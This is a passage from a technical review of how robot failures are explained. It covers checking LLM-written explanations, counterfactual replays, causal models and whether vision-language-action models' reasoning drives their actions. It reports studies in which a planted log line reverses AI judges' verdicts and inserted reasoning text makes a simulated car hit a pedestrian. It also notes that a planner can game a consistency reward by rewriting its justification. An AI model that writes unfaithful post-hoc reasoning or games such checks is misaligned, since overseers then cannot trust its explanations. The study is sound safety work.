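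The checker also missed errors. Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this counts only claims that the checker still flagged at the end. A clinician who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts found that five were wrong. After weighting, this suggests that the checker missed about 450 errors among the 14,274 claims it accepted (95% interval 95 to 963), which may well be more than the 284 it caught.

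All five missed errors were close to the correct statements. Two gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. A model that accepts paraphrases may also accept a small numerical error, which a rule that compares numbers would catch. A paraphrase can also add a claim without changing a number. For example, "The mug slipped" is close to "gripper width falls to 0 mm", but it suggests how the mug left the gripper, which the log entry doesn't record.

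#### Shared errors

Checking claims with a second model helps less if both models make the same mistakes. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the flagged claims again, and it also rejected 113 of the 235 flagged claims that agreed with the guidelines. This isn't surprising, since both models come from OpenAI and saw the same passages. The checker in the study by Sun and colleagues missed the false lesson about the bottle in a similar way.

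Disagreement between models is more informative. Of the accepted claims that the clinician reviewed, the second judge disputed 11, and 3 of those were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. A builder with little time for manual checks could start with the claims that two models disagree on.

Models also differ in how strictly they judge. Kamelhar had four of them judge reports based on the same 200 claims, with deliberate overstatements added. Opus 4.7 passed 24 reports and GPT-5.4 passed 135. In a larger test on single claims, the four judges labelled only 31% to 37% of the false ones as contradicted. The evidence store in these tests also held the claims themselves, so a judge may sometimes have received a claim as evidence for itself. The same could happen on a robot if the explainer writes its earlier answers into the log that the checker searches.

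#### Sensitivity to wording

In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), five small open models compared pairs of summaries, mostly paraphrases with the same content. Rewriting one summary in a more confident tone shifted verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points. Asking the models to go through criteria such as accuracy and fluency increased the shift to 8 to 14 points. It fell to 2 points or less when the models had to write notes with quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone. The researchers give no confidence intervals, and choosing between summaries is a different task from checking a claim. Still, it takes little effort to make a checker quote the log entry before it gives a verdict, and to show it the bare claim instead of the explainer's fluent paragraph.

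Log lines can sway a checker too. In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, Zhao and Yang (2026) showed vision-language models clips of a robot losing progress. For each model, they kept only the clips it judged correctly from the images, then added one line to the prompt, presented as an execution log, stating that the robot was advancing. This line reversed 16 of 95 correct verdicts from Gemini 3.8 Flash, 17 of 74 from Qwen3.7 Flash and 32 of 91 from GPT-6.1 Sol. A neutral line reversed 7, 3 and 0, respectively.

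A warning that the log might be inaccurate cut GPT-6.1 Sol's reversals from 32 to 1, but with Gemini the warning also removed the benefit of accurate log lines. Zhao and Yang recommend withholding the log when the question is about what the images show. In the mug run, a model that checks the shelf should get the camera image without the line "place returns SUCCESS".

### Checks in working systems

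Some robotics systems carry out parts of this procedure, but the ones described here don't judge each statement in a finished explanation separately. *RoboGaze* (2026) comes fairly close for video. One stage proposes failures, and a critic then re-examines each one and accepts it, rejects it or merges it with another. The critic should reject a "disappearance" if the object was only hidden from the camera.

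Some statements can be checked against measurements without a critic. In *RUIBench*, checks based on robot readings and camera measurements agreed with human labels for 97.3% of grasps but only 80.0% of placements. Claims that the mug left the gripper should therefore be easier to verify than claims about where it ended up.

Explainers often don't report such measurements. In tests by Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana, a language model scored the system's diagnostic reports at 69% for proposing causes but 51% for presenting results that validated a cause.

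Sun and colleagues let an agent's lesson enter a shared library for later use only if the program behind it succeeded in at least 8 of 15 trials and a second agent reproduced the repair. A separate service counts the successes from the run records, and the agents can't edit the library. On its own, this check didn't improve diagnosis much, but it did limit the harm from wrong conclusions. The number of tasks that the agent wrongly declared impossible fell only from 19.5 to 16 out of 60, while the number of those tasks that stayed unsolved fell from 14 to 8.

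The most complete example from a physical machine is *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026), about Volvo's driverless mining trucks. An investigation starts from a short ticket and a recording of several gigabytes. The system searches the recording for the last normal moment and the first error, because the time on the ticket can be minutes off. Conventional programs pick out the relevant signals, and a language model condenses them into a timeline. Several model "analysts" then propose causes and can add to the timeline, but the system tags their additions as inferred.

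If the person who filed the ticket suggested a cause, only one analyst sees the suggestion, and that analyst has to look for evidence for and against it. This is a good way to handle questions that assume a cause. Causes that several analysts reach independently rank higher, but all the analysts start from the same timeline, so an error in it could also lead them to agree.

On 12 past incidents, the system put the faulty software file among its top three suggestions 10 times, and a single agent did so 8 times. The median cost was $8.69 for the system and $0.94 for the single agent. The explanations were much harder to assess. One Volvo expert accepted at least one of the top three explanations in 9 cases, but another expert did so in only 4, and two language models used as judges didn't resolve the disagreement. In three cases the system found the right file but neither expert accepted an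 explanation.

Software operations offers some simpler ideas. *AgentRx* (2026) checks each step of an AI agent's run against a set of constraints and records every violation with its evidence. A language model then chooses the first violation that could explain the failure, and it may overrule the constraints if the context suggests otherwise. *Log-Insight* (2026) prints the raw figures behind each hypothesis, such as a network address appearing in 15.3% of error logs and in none of the logs from successful requests. An engineer can confirm such a figure with a database query in under 30 seconds. The engineers who used it said the key feature was being able to check individual hints before acting on them. Such a figure shows only an association, so the right verdict on any cause inferred from it would be "causal but untested".

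### Supported statements that mislead

An explanation can pass every one of these checks and still mislead its reader. For example, an explanation might say, "The gripper closed on the mug at 17.5 s. 'Place' returned SUCCESS at 24.8 s. At 25.6 s the camera saw no mug on the shelf." The log supports all three statements. A reader would probably conclude that somebody took the mug off the shelf, or that the camera missed it.

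Coverage catches this case because the explanation leaves out the low force and the loss, and mentions SUCCESS without adding that the gripper was empty. But a coverage list contains only the kinds of event somebody thought to include. If an engineer had lowered the grip setting that morning, and the list didn't include changes to settings, an explanation could score 3 of 3 without mentioning the change.

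Word order can also mislead. Most people will read a causal claim into "The force was 4.1 N, and the gripper lost the mug," but the sentence contains none for a checker to test. The corrected explanation therefore states that nobody has tested the link.

The objection holds for claim-by-claim checking alone, and coverage only partly answers it. Showing a timeline beside the explanation helps with some of the rest. In 8 of the 12 incidents, both Volvo experts judged that the timeline at least narrowed the search to the right area. These included two incidents where neither expert accepted any explanation. A timeline is also selective, but if a fixed program makes it, the selection doesn't depend on which cause the explanation gives.

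## Testing whether the stated cause produced the failure

A timeline can show that the mug robot's grip was weak before the mug fell. But the arm also lifted, turned and set off for the shelf before then, and an engineer can't tell from the order of the entries which of these mattered. To find out, she has to run a *counterfactual test*, in which she changes the alleged cause, holds the rest fixed, and sees whether the failure still occurs.

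### Why old logs are not enough

Searching the logs of earlier runs would take less work. Suppose the engineer does this and finds that mugs gripped with less than 5 N fall more often than others. This could be true even if grip force had no effect on whether mugs fall. The robot might grip glazed mugs gently because it classes them as fragile, and glazed mugs might fall more often because they are slippery. The glaze would then be a *confounder*, something that influences both the stated cause and the failure.

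The engineer can remove this problem with an intervention, setting the force herself and tossing a coin to decide which force each mug gets. Glazed mugs are then as likely to get a firm grip as a gentle one, so any difference in drops beyond chance comes from the force. In causal inference notation, the logs give P(drop | force = 4.1 N), while the experiment gives P(drop | do(force = 4.1 N)), where "do" means that somebody set the value from outside.

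### Replaying the mug run

The following results are invented, like the mug run itself. The engineer puts the same mug back in the same place and repeats the run 20 times at each force, in random order:

| Gripping force | Runs | Drops |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 N | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| 6.0 N | 20 | 2 (10%) |

The difference is 75 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 46 to 87. That is already a good reason to fix the grip, because it predicts how many future drops the fix would prevent.

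The engineer's original question was about one particular drop, though. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, analyse the quantity she needs, the *probability of necessity*. It is the probability that the failure would not have happened without the alleged cause, given that both did happen. For the mug it is

(0.85 − 0.10) / 0.85 ≈ 0.88

Counting drops in 100 hypothetical runs shows where this comes from. At 4.1 N, 85 of the runs end in a drop, and at 6.0 N, 10 do. If a firmer grip never causes a drop, the 10 runs that fail at 6.0 N also fail at 4.1 N. The other 75, or 88% of the 85, fail only because the force is low. This share equals 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the ratio of the two drop rates, here 8.5. A ratio of 2 would give 0.5, and Tian and Pearl mention that courts have used a doubled risk as a test of legal responsibility for this reason.

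The calculation needs two assumptions. One is *monotonicity*, meaning that a firmer grip never causes a drop. This assumption would be false if, for example, squeezing harder pushed a tapered mug out of the fingers. Without it, the true value could be anywhere from 0.88 to 1. It would be 1 if the 10 runs that fail at 6.0 N were all runs that would have gone well at 4.1 N, because the low force would then have been necessary for all 85 drops.

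The other assumption is that there is no confounding, which the coin toss ensures within the replays. But the original run also has to resemble the replays. If the mug was wet during the original run and dried before the engineer started, she tested only a dry mug. A wet one might fall just as often at 6.0 N as at the lower force, in which case raising the force would not have prevented the drop.

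The picture of 100 runs also depends on each run having a fixed outcome at each force, even if nobody knows it. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) covers the case where some outcomes are random even when every cause is fixed. In that case, if nothing hidden influences the drop, the original failure gives no information about how the same run would have gone at 6.0 N. The probability of necessity is then the chance that a mug stays in the gripper at 6.0 N, which is 0.90. This is close to the answer for fixed outcomes, but if half the runs had failed at 6.0 N, the probability would have been 0.41 with fixed outcomes and 0.50 with random ones. A report that gives a probability of necessity should therefore state which assumption it used.

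Forty runs are too few to justify reporting either estimate to two decimal places. The 95% interval around 0.88 is roughly 0.56 to 0.97. The engineer can say that the low force was probably necessary for the drop, but she would need many more runs to estimate that probability precisely. She would learn very little from a single replay, since the mug survived 3 of the 20 runs even at 4.1 N.

### What a wrong simulator does to the answer

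Forty runs with a real mug take an afternoon and may break several mugs, so many teams would use a simulator. The answer then depends on the simulated physics. Suppose the mug weighs 350 g and the logged force is the force each of two fingers applies. If we ignore the arm's acceleration, the grip can hold the mug at 4.1 N only if the friction coefficient is at least 0.42, and at 6.0 N only if it is at least 0.29.

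Suppose the real friction coefficient is 0.35, so the mug falls at 4.1 N and stays in the gripper at 6.0 N. If the simulator uses 0.50, the mug will stay in the gripper at both forces, and the engineer will look for another cause. If it uses 0.25, the mug will fall at both forces, and she will conclude that low force wasn't necessary for the fall. The second error is harder to catch because the simulator reproduces the original failure. She could catch it by simulating real runs that succeeded at 6.0 N and checking that they succeed in the simulator too.

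### Failures with more than one cause

Changing one thing at a time can also make a real cause look irrelevant. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026) points out that removing a real cause may not prevent the failure if another cause would have produced it anyway. Suppose the mug was both wet and loosely held, and either problem was enough to make it fall. It will still fall if the engineer only raises the grip force or only dries the mug, so she has to do both to find out that both mattered.

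Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues show the same thing in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026), using a simulated car that crashes on a track full of obstacles. In one scene, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough on their own to reproduce the crash. An explanation that names only these three is incomplete, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough, so removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash. Removing 1 and 3 together does. A set of causes that reproduces a failure is therefore useful for studying it, but preventing the failure requires a set whose removal stops it from happening.

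Finding such a set takes many runs. With 15 to 19 obstacles, the method needed about 50 to 2,300 simulations, depending on the track, which was fewer than when trying combinations in order of size. Repeating a simulation always gave the same result, so one run per combination was enough. On a real arm with random outcomes, replaying each of the 32 combinations of five suspected causes 20 times would take 640 runs. A practical compromise is to test each suspected cause alone, and test pairs only if no single change helps.

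### Learning the causes in advance

Another approach is to run the experiments before anything fails. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, did this for a robot that stacks one 5 cm cube on another. In a physics simulator, they dropped a cube 20,000 times, randomly choosing its sideways offsets, its height above the lower cube and the colours of both cubes. Because these values were random, no hidden factor could have influenced both them and the outcome.

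An algorithm learned a *causal Bayesian network* from the results. This is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect. The algorithm sorted each measured setting into intervals, then used statistical tests to identify which settings affect whether the cube stays on top. It found an effect for the offsets and the height but not for the colours. The table gives the probability of success for each combination of intervals.

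When a real robot fails, a program looks up the settings the robot used and searches for the nearest settings that would probably have worked. It tries every combination one change away, then two changes away, and so on, until it finds one with a predicted success rate above 80%. The explanation is the set of differences between that combination and the failed settings.

In one example, the robot released the cube 5 cm above the lower one and 1.5 cm to the side, which gave a 58% chance of success. Reducing the height by one interval, to between 3.2 and 4.5 cm, raised the chance to 91%, so the program gave "stacked too high" as the explanation. Moving the cube one interval closer to the centre would also have been enough, but the program reports whichever change it tries first. The explanation identifies a change that would probably have helped, but it doesn't show that the height contributed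 more to the failure than the offset did.

The predicted failure rate falls from 42% to 9%. If the simulator is right, the formula from the mug run gives a probability of at least (0.42 − 0.09)/0.42, or about 0.79, that the excess height was necessary for the failure.

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro also tested the simulator against 180 drops on each of two real robots. The predicted and measured success rates agreed to about 70% on their scale, which doesn't mean that the network predicted 70% of the drops correctly. The biggest differences were at greater heights, where real cubes began to fall off from around 2 or 3.5 cm. The example's recommended height is in this range, so the correction might well have failed on a real robot. One likely reason for the differences is that the simulated cubes fell without a gripper that might twist them as it let go.

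#### Causes several actions back

The robot may have made the mistake well before the failure. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks*, extended the method to towers of four cubes, using 800,000 simulated attempts. In one example, the robot placed the first cube far to the left, but the tower fell only after the second or third cube was placed. The search correctly traced the fall back to the first placement.

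Each example was checked on a real robot, with three runs at the original settings and three at the corrected ones. Running both versions is good practice, but three runs of each is very few. If the correction made no difference and three of the six runs failed, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that all three failures happened at the original settings.

The learned causes also depend on which settings the simulation covers. When most of the simulated cubes started close to the cube below, the network had no arrow from height to success, although the earlier network had one. Similarly, a network trained on grips between 5.5 and 6.5 N might have no arrow from force to drops. The search could then never return low force as a cause, even after a run at 4.1 N.

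### Searching a behaviour tree for causes

A behaviour tree already contains the rules a robot uses to make decisions, so the robot doesn't need to learn them. Love and colleagues use the tree to answer questions of the form "why A and not B?", such as why the robot ended a memory exercise instead of repeating the sequence.

While the robot runs, a recorder stores every change in its variables, along with each node's result and any action the node chose. A program then builds a causal model from the behavior tree. Each node gets one variable for whether it ran and another for what it returned, and nodes that act get a third for the action they chose. Many of the model's arrows come from the tree's layout. In a sequence, for example, an arrow goes from each node's result to the variable for whether the next node ran. The builder supplies the rest of the model by specifying which variables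 each leaf reads and changes, and how those variables affect one another.

To answer a question, the program restores the values recorded at the moment the question is about. It then changes each variable in the model that could have influenced A, one at a time, and recalculates after each change. If the result is B, the variable's original value is a reason for A. If no single change produces B, the program changes two variables at once, then three, up to a set limit.

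A small example shows how this works. Love and colleagues describe a tree in which a fallback node at the root contains a sequence, and the sequence starts with a condition leaf that returns Success only if a certain statement is true. Let the statement be "a mug is visible". It was false, so the leaf returned Failure, and the question is why it didn't return Success. Only four variables could have influenced the result, and all of them are either true or false, so the program makes four changes:

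| Change | The leaf's new result |
|---|---|
| The root does not run | Invalid |
| The sequence does not run | Invalid |
| The leaf does not run | Invalid |
| "A mug is visible" is true | Success |

A node that doesn't run returns Invalid, so the first three changes produce neither the original result nor the one in the question. Only the last change produces Success. The answer is that the leaf failed because no mug was visible and would have succeeded if one had been.

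For the mug run, an engineer could ask why the robot ran "place" instead of stopping. The search would return the Success result from "move", since a Failure there would have ended the sequence. It would not return the gripper's width at 21.3 s, because no leaf checked the width during the move and changing it would have had no effect. This is useful in an explainer because a language model might easily write that the robot "believed it was still holding the mug".

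Explaining why the mug fell is harder because the tree contains no rule about friction. The builder would have to add one that links gripping force to drops. Without this rule, the search can't find gripping force as a cause, and if the rule is wrong, the search will return a wrong cause. The rule would also have to give the same result every time, because the method assumes a deterministic model and can't represent a grip that fails in 17 runs out of 20.

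#### How well the search did

To test the search, Love and colleagues ran a tree twice, changing one starting variable the second time. They found the first point where the two runs differed, used the search to explain the second run's behaviour there, and checked whether the altered variable was among the answers. With randomly generated trees, 1,113 of 1,800 changes made no difference to the robot's behaviour. In the other 687 cases, the search always found the altered variable. It also did so in all 196 usable cases from the memory exercise, a more realistic task with 33 tree nodes and 26 variables. An answer in that task took about half a second on average.

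For comparison, phi4 and DeepSeek-R1 answered the same questions from the same information, with examples of correct answers to guide them. One prompt asked for a single reason and the other for several:

| Explainer, memory exercise | Found the altered variable | Answers naming a nonexistent variable |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 100% | none |
| phi4, single reason | 6% | 188 of 190 |
| phi4, several reasons | 20% | 161 of 195 |
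| DeepSeek-R1 32B, single reason | 45% | 8 of 195 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, several reasons | 53% | 31 of 179 |

The perfect score shows that the program works on fairly complicated trees, but it doesn't show that the program would find the causes of failures on a real robot. The test changes one variable in a deterministic system, where even the noise in the simulated user's answers was the same in both runs. The search then changes one variable at a time in a model of that same system. Changing the altered variable back should reproduce the first run, so a search without bugs will always find that variable.

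The score also doesn't penalize long answers. In the memory exercise, the search returned 9.7 explanations on average and as many as 37. A language model limited to one reason could give a good one and still miss the variable the researchers had altered.

A fairer measure in the same study counts how often a model's reasons were on the search's list of valid reasons. With the single-reason prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59% and phi4 scored 4%, so the original scoring explains some of DeepSeek-R1's poor result but none of phi4's. The researchers' causal model determines which reasons count as valid. This matters little here because they built the simulated user from the same rules. On a real robot, a language model might name a true cause that the builder had left out of the causal model, and this measure would count it as an error.

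The biggest limitation is that both models were small and had to answer in one go from one long prompt. Love and colleagues accept that splitting the work into steps might help, but they expect models to keep inventing explanations because they regard hallucination as inevitable. This seems too pessimistic for a language model that can run the behaviour tree and test its guesses before answering. Still, a builder who already has a behaviour tree gains little by having a language model guess what a search can calculate in half a second. The model is more useful for turning an engineer's question into a formal one and for choosing which of 37 reasons to mention.

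### Tests of stronger models

Canale and Soulis (2026) later ran a similar test on much stronger models in *ReplayRCA*, using software agents instead of robots. They collected 62 failed runs in which an AI agent had handled refunds, product recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. They showed each run to 13 recent models and asked each model for the decisive mistake and one action to replace it. They then restored the shop to its state just before the step the model named, carried out the replacement, and let the original agent continue from there, five times.

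Some of these continuations would have succeeded anyway. When the researchers restarted runs from a random step without changing anything, 27.7% succeeded. So they also replayed the agent's own action five times at each step a model chose, and subtracted that success rate. An engineer who sees the mug reach the shelf after one try with a new grip force needs the same control, so the mug replays include 20 runs at 4.1 N.

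After this subtraction, Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 36.1, though the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

Similar diagnoses could have very different effects. In one run, nine models chose to correct an email at step 43, and this worked in at least four of five continuations. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund amount one step earlier. None of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the agent's original action.

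Agreement between models was also a poor guide. Of all the models, GPT-6 Astra most often picked the same step as the majority of the others, but it ranked only eighth at repairing failures. A builder who checks an explainer by asking several other models whether they agree is therefore not measuring whether the explanation is right.

These results suggest that current models can find useful corrections for many failures, but are wrong often enough that their corrections need testing. The results don't show how often such models would invent variables in Love and colleagues' task. A correction that works also doesn't always identify the original cause, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step can make the run succeed. Rubber pads on the mug robot's fingers might likewise prevent drops from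 both a weak grip and a wet mug, so their success wouldn't show which had caused the original drop.

### When nobody can replay the failure

Canale and Soulis could restore their simulated shop exactly. An engineer can't do this with a physical robot's surroundings, and sometimes the mug has broken. The engineer can still test some claims by feeding the recorded sensor data back into the robot's software. This works well for claims about decisions, such as whether the robot would have stopped if the tree had included a grip check, but only up to the first command that differs from the original run. After that, the recorded images show the results of movements the robot would no longer have made.

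For physical causes, she could check the logs of earlier runs, but these are weaker evidence than they appear. Tian and Pearl show that without assumptions about confounding, such data are compatible with any probability of necessity from 0 to 1. This holds even if the logs contain a million runs and a firmer grip never does harm.

Experiments on similar objects can narrow the range. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the logs cover 1,000 runs with various mugs. The robot used a low force in 100 of them and dropped 85 mugs, or 85%. It used the normal force in the other 900 and dropped 45, or 5%. Treating these figures as experimental results would give (0.85 − 0.05)/0.85, or 0.94.

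Now suppose the engineer grips a random sample of the same kinds of mug at the normal force and finds that 7% fall, or 70 in every 1,000. The original runs at the normal force account for 45 of these, so 25 of the 100 mugs in the low-force runs would have fallen at the normal force too, presumably because the robot tends to grip slippery mugs gently.

If all 25 mugs that would have fallen from a firm grip are among the 85 that did fall, the low force was necessary for the other 60 drops, or 71%. But up to 15 of the 25 could be mugs that survived the gentle grip. In that case, only 10 of the 85 would have fallen anyway, and the low force was necessary for 75 drops, or 88%. The probability for a typical low-force drop is between 0.71 and 0.88, so the 0.94 from the logs alone was too high. Random error in the 7% would widen this range.

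If no such experiment is possible either, "the low force caused the drop" has to stay labelled as untested. The engineer can still rule out causes that came after the drop or that a working sensor would have registered. If several remain, it may be cheaper to fix them all than to find out which one was responsible, as with the simulated door robot that corrected both its timing and its force. The explanation could then read:

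The robot picked up the mug with a gripping force of 4.1 N, below the specified 6.0 N. In tests with similar mugs, a low force made drops much more likely. This mug broke, so nobody could test whether the specified force would have held it.

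## Explaining failures of robots controlled by neural networks

The mug robot's log was useful because separate modules passed named results, such as a detection or a return code, to one another. A *vision-language-action model* replaces most of these modules with one neural network, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. DeepThinkVLA, a research model for robot arms, outputs ten steps of movement at a time. Each step is seven numbers: three to move the gripper, three to rotate it, and one to open or close it.

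Suppose someone tells such a robot to put the mug on the shelf, and it puts a bowl there instead. The explainer writes, "It mistook the bowl for the mug." With the earlier robot, an engineer could check the log for a detection entry that labelled the bowl as a mug. This robot's log contains only images, the instruction and motor commands. The arm may have gone to the bowl because the bowl was nearer, or was where the mug usually stood in the training examples. The log doesn't show whether the network confused the two objects, so the right verdict on the explainer's statement is "unrecorded".

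Claims about physical events are easier to check. The gripper still has sensors, so an engineer can find out whether the force was low and rerun the task with a firmer grip. But she no longer has any record of why the robot chose one movement over another.

### Reasoning written before the movement

Some of these models write a few sentences of reasoning before they act. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepThinkVLA, where the task is to turn on a stove. The reasoning gives the positions of the stove, its knob and the robot arm, and ends with "Turn the knob on the stove." The robot's movement may not depend on this text, which is another output of the same network, even though the text looks like the missing reason when it appears in a log.

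Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, write the usual order, thinking and then acting, as a product of two probabilities:

P(text, action | image, instruction) = P(text | image, instruction) × P(action | text, image, instruction)

The last factor still includes the image, so the network can choose a movement from the image and ignore the text.

Such text can improve performance even if it never influences a movement. A network trained to describe scenes may learn to tell objects apart better, which would help it act. Lin and colleagues trained models to act first and explain afterwards, so the explanations couldn't have influenced the actions. In both driving and robot manipulation, these models did better than models that reasoned first and models that wrote nothing. The models also differed in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect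 of the order, but it does show that a model can write explanations and perform well without using them. A builder should therefore find out which order a controller uses, because text written after the action is a post-hoc explanation, even when the controller itself wrote it.

Other designs do not reason in text. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) argues that a sentence like "first complete subtask 1" covers too many movements to help with the next one. Its model reasons in lists of numbers that it never turns into words. On two real robots, the model raised average success on subtasks by 40.4% and 26.3% over π0.5, a strong model without this step. If later tests confirm such gains, builders will have a good reason to give up readable reasoning.

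### Scoring the reasoning for consistency

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning *functional* if it improves performance and *faithful* if it reflects the process that selects the action. They looked for a connection between the two in Alpamayo, NVIDIA's driving model, by comparing versions from before and after a round of reinforcement learning (training with rewards). An annotator judged both versions' reasoning in 200 driving scenes, and the researchers recorded which version planned a path closer to the one an expert drove.

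The newer version's steering improved most reliably in scenes where its reasoning was also better. But it also improved in scenes where neither version's reasoning matched the scene, and in some where the older version reasoned better, so better reasoning can't explain those gains. The researchers call the link between reasoning and steering inconclusive, which seems right because some of the six categories contain few of the 200 scenes.

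They then built a critic, Pinocchio, to score reasoning automatically. It makes five yes-or-no checks on the steps of a driving planner, which describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and then outputs a path. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the critic's training data, and its labels matched the majority of four human annotators in about 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. On new examples, the critic's balanced accuracy against Gemini's labels ranged from 0.78 to 0.94.

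The team trained one planner on path accuracy alone and another on path accuracy plus the critic's score. Gemini judged how often each passed the checks in about 20,000 scenes from German roads:

| Check | Path accuracy only | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| The description matches the image | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| The justification follows from the description | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| The manoeuvre follows from the justification | 95.5% | 97.3% |
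| The path carries out the manoeuvre | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| The path carries out the justification | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| All five | 43.4% | 61.4% |

The path error was about 4% higher with the critic. The researchers also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. The planner trained with the critic recognised the hazard and responded to it appropriately in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. These percentages correspond to five scenes and three, so the 1.6-fold improvement the researchers report is a difference of two scenes.

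A high score doesn't show that the reasoning determined the path. A controller could choose the path from the image, write a matching justification, and pass all five checks. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this and call consistency "necessary but not sufficient" for *mechanistic faithfulness*, a stronger property which requires, for example, that replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" in the reasoning makes the car turn right. The critic's only inputs are the finished text and path, so its score is a behavioural proxy for faithfulness. Training on the score makes it even weaker evidence, because a planner can earn the reward by changing its text to match its driving.

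The stronger standard may also be too strict for robot arms, since it allows the image to affect the action only through the text. "Pick up the mug" doesn't give the mug's position to the nearest centimetre, so an arm has to use the image as well. A controller could therefore fail the standard even if it reached for the mug because of the text it wrote.

### Choosing movements that match the plan

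Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) study robot arms that write a plan and then fail to follow it in *Do What You Say*. They call the mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome of the actions a faithfulness gap. In one example, the robot wrote that it needed to pick up the soup, then grasped the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, one of their models wrote correct plans every time, and most failures came from the movements. An explainer that copied the plan would describe what the robot should have done rather than what it did.

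Their method, SEAL, chooses among possible movements before the robot acts:

1. The controller writes the next step of its plan.
2. It proposes ten sequences of actions for that step.
3. A simulator plays out each sequence and produces an image of the result.
4. GPT-4o compares the starting image and the predicted image with the plan, and passes or rejects the sequence.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

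SEAL succeeded 94% to 97% of the time on familiar tasks. On tasks that combined known skills in new ways, it beat earlier methods by up to 15%. With a changed background and camera angle, it succeeded 45% of the time, more than 17 points above the next best method. All the tests ran in simulation, where copies of the same simulator predicted the outcomes. A real robot would need a learned model or a digital copy of its surroundings, and errors in either would let some bad movements through. The researchers also found GPT-4o unreliable on fine contact between the gripper and an object.

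SEAL makes actions agree with plans by rejecting actions that don't match. The sequence that grasped the soup may have been among the ten candidates by chance, not because of the plan. But the plan did affect which sequence the robot carried out, so a builder who uses this method should log all ten candidates and GPT-4o's verdicts. Those entries would support an explanation that most neural controllers don't allow, such as "the robot rejected four movements because their predicted results didn't match its plan".

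Without a filter, a plan and an action can still agree because both depend on the same image. If the image shows a mug, the network may generate the plan "pick up the mug" and make the robot reach for the mug, even if the plan has no effect on the movement.

### Editing the written reasoning

The direct way to test whether a model's text affects its movement is to change the text, keep the image and instruction the same, and see whether the movement changes. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this with driving models and also measured how often each model's actions matched its text. ORION's actions matched its text in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. Alpamayo 1.5's rate was often much lower, and was only 13% in one setting.

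The edits reversed this ranking. The researchers inserted a text that ORION had written while braking at every step along an empty road. The planned path became shorter in 81.9% of steps, by 0.437 m on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense gave almost the same result (81.4% and 0.429 m), and repeating the single word "depicts" had an effect nearly twice as large, so the text was affecting ORION's driving, but not through its meaning.

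Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its text. When the researchers inserted text about a car ahead while the road was empty, the model travelled 20.1 m less in 5.9 seconds. When they inserted text saying the road was clear, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four simulated trials, although it always stopped when it wrote its own text. The same insertion had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. The simulator looked unlike the roads Alpamayo was trained on, which probably made the model rely on text more than usual.

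#### Two results from one robot arm

Trinh and colleagues edited DeepThinkVLA's reasoning in ten simulated tabletop tasks. They swapped object names in the instruction, in the reasoning, or in both, and ran each version 600 times:

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
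| Object names swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same wrong instruction, so the 47.8-point difference comes from the reasoning. Success rose on all ten tasks. Before the run, the team predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but the gap was 38 points. The reasoning text therefore matters a lot in these tasks, but the instruction probably also affects the movement directly.

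Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, edited the same model's reasoning and found almost no effect on success. The model completed 86% of 100 simulated runs with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. Reversing the stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release", also gave 91%. The uncertainty is about 10 points either way. The edits changed the gripper command in 19% to 27% of cases, so the text had some influence, but the changes didn't match its meaning.

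The choice of tasks explains much of the disagreement. In the tasks Trinh and colleagues used, one scene allows ten goals, so only language specifies which one the robot should pursue. In three other groups of tasks, where the scene determines more of what the robot should do, swapping names in the reasoning lowered performance by only 3 to 6 points, compared with 19 in the first group. Karnik and colleagues used a benchmark that covers all four groups and always gave correct instructions, so the robot needed its written reasoning less.

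An engineer therefore has to test whether DeepThinkVLA used its reasoning in the scene where the robot failed, because no single answer applies to every failure.

Karnik and colleagues also compared what the robot wrote with what its fingers did next. When the text stated an intention to grasp or release, the fingers moved that way in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and barely moved in the rest. The 9.0% figure makes the mismatch look worse than it is, because a robot may reasonably write "grasp the pot" while its hand is still on the way. The opposite movements are harder to explain this way.

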